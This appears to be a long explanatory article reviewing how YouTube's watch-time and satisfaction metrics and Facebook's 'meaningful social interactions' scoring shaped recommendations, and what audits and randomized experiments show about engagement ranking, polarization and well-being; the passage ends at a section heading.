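Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that many people felt they had wasted the hours they spent each night watching sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. He had watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace, thought it was really good, and realized that YouTube's data didn't show how much he had liked it. McFadden told this story in a Reuters report that Arab News carried in late 2017. By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked them to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale, from among the best they had seen to among the worst.

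The company has given several dates for this correction. Wojcicki and Goodrow write that satisfaction entered recommendations as early as 2015. A spokeswoman gave 2016 in Bergen and Shaw (2019), *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, and the survey feature that Reuters described arrived in January 2017. These are probably stages of one gradual change, which started with likes, dislikes and a few surveys and ended with a model that predicts survey answers for everyone. Even if the change began in 2015, YouTube had already ranked by watch time for about three years without a built-in way to ask viewers whether the time was well spent. Reuters also reported that maximizing viewing time was still the company's main goal.

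YouTube hasn't published a figure comparable to the 20% fall in views to show how the surveys affected satisfaction. But its staff could already see a new fault. If a user said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best of the week, the system would recommend it, and others like it, more widely. Goodrow said in 2017 that he would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

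Part of the problem is that people who would hate a channel mostly don't watch it, so they don't vote on its videos. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than thirty likes for every dislike. Votes can also be misleadingly negative, because large numbers of viewers sometimes gang up on a video, as they did on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies.

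Goodrow's 2021 post reports that most viewers in YouTube's surveys didn't want recommendations of this kind, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. Both findings can be true while a personalized system still recommends such videos to the few people who will watch for hours and give them five stars. A better model of satisfaction will be better at finding those people.

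### Overruling satisfaction

So in January 2019 YouTube overrode the survey results and announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth claims and falsehoods about events like the September 11 attacks. YouTube identified such videos using human evaluators and models trained on their judgements. Up to nine evaluators judged a single video, and doctors assessed claims about specific medical treatments. Goodrow later told Tubefilter (2021) that responsibility came first, then satisfaction.

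In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported the result of more than thirty changes made that year. US watch time on such videos from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. The company compared four weeks in September and October with the level in January, when it began making the changes.

That is a large effect, and it shows that YouTube could steer its recommender when it chose to. But the figure leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from elsewhere. If half of all borderline viewing had come from the recommendations in question, and the other half stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 35%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the actual change in the total because, as The Washington Post noted, YouTube didn't release the underlying figures, such as how much time people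 still spent on the videos. YouTube also used its own models to identify borderline videos, so the 70% presumably leaves out any that the models missed. Outside researchers have run audits on a separate question, whether the recommender had been leading people toward extreme videos in the first place.

The correction was also slow. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, had proposed much the same policy before he left the company in 2016, but YouTube turned it down. After the US launch, the changes took until March 2021 to reach every market, according to a YouTube fact sheet. By then the company also had a numerical target, which was to keep recommended borderline videos below 0.5% of views.

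Meanwhile, YouTube was trying to include quality in its internal metrics. In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that it had introduced two new internal measures over the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. Both measures also affected search results, ads and what creators earned, although YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time. Executives had also begun to discuss rewarding videos based on a rubric for "responsibility". YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics.

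### The metrics in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal before a Los Angeles jury in a trial over social media addiction. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he said, according to Dawn. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported that he described the metric as a measure of value to users. This may be a fair account of the current system, but it is hard to reconcile with the years from 2012 to 2016, when, by his own account, he checked the watch-time graph every day, including on vacation.

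YouTube's staff now talk about watch time differently. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in 2025 that the company tries to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", Search Engine Journal reported. In a September 2026 interview that PPC Land summarized, he said YouTube aims for long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel that it delivered. He explained that not all time is valuable, since someone may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. That roughly describes the ten-minute bow-tie video that Goodrow had wanted to rank first.

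The newest corrections again rely on judgements about the videos themselves. In January, YouTube promised in *From the CEO* (2026) to reduce the spread of low-quality AI-generated videos by building on the systems it uses against spam and clickbait. It also said parents would be able to limit their children's time on Shorts, its feed of short videos, to zero. In October, the company said it would stop recommending unoriginal Shorts (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*). YouTube has not published measurements of these changes' effects.

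YouTube has also changed some of the raw signals. Since August 2026 it has counted a view from the first frame, which makes the public view count an even weaker sign of interest than it was in 2011. It still pays creators based on a stricter count. In June it replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, so viewers there lost one of the easiest ways to report a bad recommendation.

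## What happened when Facebook rewarded comments, reshares and reactions?

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change that it expected to reduce the time people spent on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told product teams to shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. Fortune (2018) reported that by the end of the month, changes to the feed had cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%.

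Facebook chose a metric with users' well-being in mind and accepted a tradeoff, as critics of YouTube's watch-time metric might have asked it to do.

Facebook also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares all fell during 2017. People had also been posting less about their own lives for years, and the company feared that they would eventually leave. In a training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

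After the reporting came out, Zuckerberg argued in a reply, which circulated as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, that a company that put profit over people would not have made a change that it knew would reduce time on the site. The argument has some force, but Facebook accepted that loss partly to stop a decline that it considered more dangerous. Concern for users and concern for the business both favoured the change in January 2018, and they conflicted only later, when staff proposed corrections that might reduce engagement.

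### How Facebook chose the points

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The details are public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress, and journalists later obtained them. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, takes these points from a note dated December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
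| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The Journal lists the same values for likes, reactions and significant comments, but gives an RSVP 30 points. The Washington Post story *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) also says a reaction was worth five likes and a reply up to 30. The accounts agree on the values that matter for the argument below.

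The team had little more than a month to choose the point values. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The point values therefore reflected both what people called meaningful and what would get them to post more.

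The survey suggested that people cared more about whom they interacted with than how, which helped Facebook set the closeness multipliers. Many people also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The formula still counted a reshare with a few words of comment as worth thirty likes.

Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society noticed a larger gap in the note, which didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or about the comments they might leave on other people's posts. Facebook had learned that people value comments in general, and it applied the finding to every comment. Silver and Sutton's design similarly uses feedback from users to help set the weights on measured signals. Facebook had plenty of feedback, but had collected it before anyone could see what the new weights would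 do.

### A baby photo and an argument

Suppose a thousand people see each of two posts, and Facebook's models correctly predict the responses below. The first post is a friend's baby photo, and the second is a political article with strangers arguing in the comments. The response counts are invented, and the photo's multiplier of 1 is an assumption.

| | Baby photo | Political article |
|---|---|---|
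| Likes, at 1 point | 200 | 10 |
| Reactions, at 5 points | 10 "love" = 50 | 20 "angry" = 100 |
| Significant comments, at 30 points | 5 = 150 | 60 = 1,800 |
| Total | 400 | 1,910 |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | **400** | **573** |

More than twice as many people respond to the photo, but the article scores higher, even after the large discount for strangers. It stays ahead as long as a significant comment is worth more than about 17 likes.

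The formula doesn't distinguish kind comments from furious ones. The five-word minimum may even favour furious comments, since "Congratulations, she's beautiful!" is too short to qualify, while "People like you are ruining this country" is long enough.

### Did it help users?

MSI mostly worked for the company. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that called it "beneficial for most metrics". That note reports more time spent looking at the feed, while Hagey and Horwitz report less time on the platform. Both could be true, since the feed is only part of Facebook.

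The benefit was uneven and didn't last. By April 2018 optimizing for MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer got people to open the app more often.

The company also tried to find out whether users were better off. Cunningham and colleagues report from the leaked documents that, in a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 200 of every 1,000 people had given the top answer under the old ranking, 201 would have done so under the new one. MSI ranking barely changed users' ratings of the feed's relevance or of whether it showed them people who were important to them.

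Zuckerberg had said publicly that the change was meant to improve well-being. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their well-being, comparing users who had the new ranking with a group held out from it for six months, and found no difference. If the respondents were split evenly between the two groups, a survey of this size should usually detect an average difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. So the change probably didn't make the average user noticeably happier or unhappier.

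Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. These answers are harder to interpret, because many things besides the formula may have changed that year.

Like an A/B test of YouTube's switch to watch time, the holdout tests also can't fully measure the effect of posters adapting to the formula. If a political party responds by writing nastier posts, users in both groups get them.

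### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

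BuzzFeed had its own reasons to object, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's research that November supported part of the complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a controversial article may attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other. Either way, publishers have much the same reason to write articles that attract angry comments.

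Political parties in Europe described the same pressure to Facebook researchers, who reported it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

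Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an adversarial failure, but it differs from breeding cobras to collect a bounty because people really were writing long comments, often to each other.

It is uncertain how much of the nastiness came from the formula. A party that runs negative campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism, which may explain some of the rise.

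An outside study of local party pages in the United States had a better comparison because it also looked at Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages rose significantly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter, which makes general political news a less likely explanation for the rise. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The result also shows only which party gained engagement, not how angry its posts were.

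Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This is very likely right, but the staff had made the narrower claim that the formula was giving publishers and parties a reason to be more divisive. The parties were telling the staff this directly.

### The "angry" reaction

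Facebook added five emoji reactions beside the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than pressing "like" and shows a stronger response. It also expected posts with many reactions to keep people engaged.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Post's account of this. Facebook gave "love" five points as well as "angry", but the Post's headline, "Five points for anger", makes it sound as though Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. Facebook's mistake was to treat all the reactions alike. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although pressing it led Facebook to show more posts of that kind. The objective therefore counted some negative feedback as positive.

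The correction took about three years:

| When | "Angry", in likes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Facebook gives all five reactions the same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | It lowers all five equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Staff propose lower weights for "angry", without success |
| 2020 | 1.5 | It lowers all five again |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | It stops counting "angry" and sets "love" and "sad" at 2 |

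In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A proposal circulated that July would have counted several types of reaction as either one like each or nothing. It required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values, and at the last minute they decided against using it worldwide.

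One cautious employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But a weight of zero only stops the formula from counting anger as a sign that people want more, and doesn't penalize angry posts.

Facebook finally changed the weight of angry reactions because research found that people consistently disliked getting them on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Public relations also influenced the new weight. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

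After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before. As far as these measurements show, the company had kept a harmful weight for years without gaining anything from it.

However, this correction had little effect on scores. In 2020 people pressed "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added only about 2.1 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. In the earlier example, most of the article's score comes from comments, so removing the angry reactions only lowers it from 573 to 543 points, and the article still beats the baby photo.

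In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character ones. Until then, a comment consisting of just a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

### Corrections one topic at a time

Reshares were harder to fix because Facebook's "downstream MSI" term also raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. You might have little interest in a rumour about vaccines, but Facebook could still show it to you because your friends and their friends would probably argue about it.

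Facebook researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Other platforms have seen a similar pattern. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several participants said that widely shared posts tended to be lower quality, especially those with long chains of reshares or high predicted downstream engagement.

In the spring of 2020, Facebook cut back the downstream term for political and health posts after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed doing the same more widely. According to her memo about a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing this correction to MSI but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

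In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research and accused the Journal of selective quotation. He argued that some fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem, so rejecting an idea doesn't mean ignoring the evidence for it. This is true in general, but he didn't discuss the MSI weights or explain what users would have lost from a wider change to the downstream term.

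Correcting the ranking for one topic also requires software that can recognize that topic. A leaked Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, acknowledges that the classifier for political content missed a lot of it in many countries at risk of violence. The team planned a month-long test in most of the highest-priority countries, excluding the United States. One version removed the downstream sharing term from all posts, another slowed fast-moving reshares, and a third demoted reshares far from the original poster. The team preferred these general changes partly because they didn't require judging each post. Facebook had already demoted distant reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff said it reduced inflammatory content.

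Even when the software detected a bad post, the penalty could be too weak. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook's demotion might cut a score in half, but a post that dropped from a billion points to half a billion would still appear at the top of the feed.

Facebook made its largest correction in 2021, and only for political posts. That August, it announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that it was expanding tests that put "less emphasis" on predicted comments and shares for these posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a stronger internal statement that Facebook would "take away all weight" that raised a post because of those two predictions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides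 of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

By then, three and a half years had passed since Facebook launched MSI, and more than two since its staff had heard from the parties. The correction also left out other divisive material. Peretti had complained about junk science, gross images and posts about race, and a rule for political posts doesn't obviously cover any of these.

Besides removing the two predictions, Facebook demoted political content more broadly, which had its own drawbacks. Social Media Today, summarizing later reporting by the Journal, says views of content from publishers Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Facebook later began gradually restoring political content.

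## How strong is the evidence that optimizing engagement harms users?

Much of the evidence about YouTube and Facebook comes from leaked documents or from the companies themselves. Outside researchers have also run audits and randomized experiments, and their findings are less dramatic than the leaks.

The strength of the evidence depends on the type of harm. There is fairly good evidence that feeds show people posts they say they don't want, at least for politics on Twitter. The evidence that ranking changes people's attitudes is mixed, and there is little sign that a different ranking makes the average user happier. Only a few studies separate the effect of engagement metrics from other possible causes, such as social media in general or the accounts people choose to follow.

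### Do people want the posts that ranking picks?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful audit, and it studies Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. These newest tweets roughly reflect people's own choice of whom to follow, so the difference between the two sets reflects what the ranking adds.

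Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about hostility between the two political sides. The table shows the ranked tweets' average rating minus the chronological tweets' average. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets vary.

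| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, which is a large difference. The differences in what people wanted are much smaller and mixed. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which fits Twitter's 2019 claim that ranking made users more satisfied, but they liked the political tweets that the ranking chose less than those in the chronological feed.

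Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference, meaning what people say they want rather than what they engage with. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed was less angry, sad and anxious, and contained fewer partisan tweets and fewer political attacks.

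However, nearly all of the reduction in partisan tweets came from dropping tweets by the other side. The new feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Apparently many people want less hostility mainly when it's aimed at them. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced the attacks without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers chose that tie-break based on their own judgement of what a good feed looks like, much as YouTube did when it decided to overrule satisfaction on flat-earth videos.

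The stated-preference feed is only a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it drew on twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. Still, the readers' political bias alone doesn't explain the main finding, since the researchers got similar results when they also had GPT-4 label the tweets.

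A later study of X found a related mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed. The researchers compared the order of the users' own values with the order in those posts, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse).

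The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking boosted among those accounts' posts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the Twitter audit that ranking shows people posts they don't want, because someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about a war.

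### Does ranking change attitudes?

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users to a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After up to three months, the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

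Another experiment in the same project reduced the amount of content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the change also reduced uncivil language in their feeds but had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

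These are large, careful experiments, but they tested Facebook as it was in late 2020. By then the company had begun to correct its 2018 formula, so the results are less informative about the version the European parties complained about.

Smaller experiments that targeted hostile posts directly did find changes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 people installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds, so the experiment didn't need X's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week. Each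 group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of the usual change in Americans' feelings toward the other party. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the people who saw fewer hostile posts.

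The extension also asked people how they felt while scrolling. Those shown fewer hostile posts were about five points less angry and four points less sad, again out of 100. These differences didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of the same kind, which compared five rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, X and Reddit. Researchers submitted ideas for rankings, and judges helped choose which to test. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election and included 9,386 people. One ranking promoted posts with qualities like compassion and reasoning, and a second version of it also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that supporters of both parties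 would probably find valuable and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about those supporters.

Together the five rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test by luck. But the effect is probably real, because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

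The new rankings made people a little less hostile, but they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the stereotype-challenging posts.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram removed algorithmic ranking for people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of introducing it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the algorithm was new to those of them who were assigned to the ranked feed.

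For users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also put more weight on issues like immigration and crime, and their views on the war in Ukraine moved toward the Kremlin's. Switching the algorithm off for users who already had it on had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

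The likely explanation is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this effect. The chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the comparison group. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

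If the explanation is right, the 2020 experiments are less reassuring, because a ranking can have changed people's views even if removing it changes nothing. It also casts doubt on the idea that errors in an objective can be corrected afterwards, because even if a company changes the weights in a day, its users keep the accounts they followed under the old ones.

Whether a shift to the right is harmful is a political question. The study shows that a feed can change some opinions without the user asking for it, and a shift to the left would have shown the same.

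### Does ranking make people unhappy?

Most of the evidence does not show that optimizing engagement harms users. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction in either direction, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being after six months. These results are consistent with Facebook's own well-being survey.

Leaving a platform altogether seems to have a larger effect. In deactivation experiments, researchers pay a random group of users to switch off their accounts and compare them with people who keep using theirs. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A later field experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*,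 concluded that using Facebook made people better informed about politics and worse off emotionally.

These results are weak evidence about engagement metrics. Someone who quits Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also their friends' photos, notifications, arguments and news, and gets back the time they spent on all of it. If quitting improves well-being and reordering the feed doesn't, the more plausible cause is the medium, or the hours it takes up. Engagement ranking may still be partly responsible for those hours, since people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without it.

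The results also depend on what researchers ask. Stray and colleagues point out that ranking changes tend to affect people's answers about recent experiences on a platform more readily than their answers to broad questions about attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues likewise detected anger during scrolling that had disappeared by the later survey. A company that only asked people once or twice a year how satisfied they were with life would have missed both effects.

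### Is the metric to blame?

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing engagement. X's ranked feed adds posts from accounts users don't follow, and Gauthier and colleagues found that it showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed. These differences may come partly from predicted engagement and partly from other rules or what X's owner wants. The 2020 experiments may instead understate the harm from optimizing engagement, because Facebook's ranked feed also included quality terms. Those terms may be why people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed.

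Milli and colleagues' re-ranking comes closer to isolating the metric, because it changed only the objective and kept the same tweets, people and platform. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network where outsiders can build their own feeds, went further by having people use the feeds. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks in 2024. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users.

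Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that engagement ranking amplified toxic political posts and posts that set groups against each other in moral and emotional terms. A diversified feed reduced exposure to these posts without making people's overall experience worse. This is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see, because the researchers wrote the ranking themselves and knew what was in it.

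Users' own behaviour is still part of the mechanism. Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and the system treats those replies as interest and shows them more such posts. Twitter's published weights counted replies far more heavily than likes, so a few objecting replies could outweigh many likes.

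If this is right, it would be misleading to say that people "really" want the posts that annoy them, because their behaviour contained better evidence of what they valued and the formula gave it less weight. But the evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

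Some evidence also suggests that hostile posts aren't necessary for engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones did no better than moderate ones. In the first version of their paper, demoting hostile posts had no significant effect on use. But in the final version, which *Science* published in 2025, people whose feeds demoted hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

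Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but raised time on X by 0.32. If X had already been maximizing time well, outsiders with a browser extension shouldn't have been able to increase it. The extension covered only desktop computers, so people may have offset the increase by using X less on their phones. If they didn't, X was probably showing some posts that were bad for both its users and its engagement, which is as much a failure to optimize engagement as a consequence of optimizing it.

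### Did YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos?

Critics long suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step from ordinary political videos to extreme ones, and several early studies supported this. Milli and colleagues write that later studies found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. One of these studies, by Annie Chen and others in 2023, concluded that such routes help bring already resentful users to extremist channels. Gauthier and colleagues also write that studies of YouTube have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they agree with.

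Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Some audits use automated accounts that watch a chosen set of videos and record what YouTube suggests next. This can show that a path to extreme videos exists, but not how many people take it. Recording what real people watch measures that better, though it may miss paths that few people follow. The date also matters, because audits done after January 2019 tested a system that YouTube had already begun to correct.

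The later findings make it unlikely that recommendations turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. Recommendations may still have played a part, because viewers may have subscribed to channels that were first recommended to them, as users on X did when they followed recommended accounts. But viewers' own interest clearly explains much of what they watched.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of this argument. It reviews behavioural research and concludes that people overestimate how much problematic content the average user sees, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and how much social media causes problems such as polarization. This is compatible with the findings of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Budak also worked on, because ranking can have a small effect on polarization without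 being one of its main causes.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

Like Facebook's holdout tests, these experiments can't show how politicians and publishers would adapt if a platform changed its formula for everyone. They involved only a few thousand volunteers with a browser extension, too few to give a party a reason to rewrite its posts.

Experiments can also miss effects that spread between friends. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized people went on to like and share less polarizing posts. If a platform gave everyone the new ranking, each user's friends would therefore share slightly less polarizing posts, adding to the ranking's direct effect. In an experiment, almost all of a participant's friends still have the old feed. Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to have a larger effect for these reasons, and because they couldn't change feeds on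 phones. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a ranking lowers the well-being of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. On a platform with a billion users, it would harm ten million people, but average well-being would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect that drop, so even Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was far too small.

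Researchers could look for the effect within the vulnerable group if they knew who belonged to it, but their samples often leave out people who are likely to. The studies led by Milli, Piccardi and Stray all recruited only adults, so they didn't directly measure effects on teenagers. A null result for the average adult also doesn't resolve lawsuits over social media addiction, which mostly concern what happened to particular people.

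### What a null result still rules out

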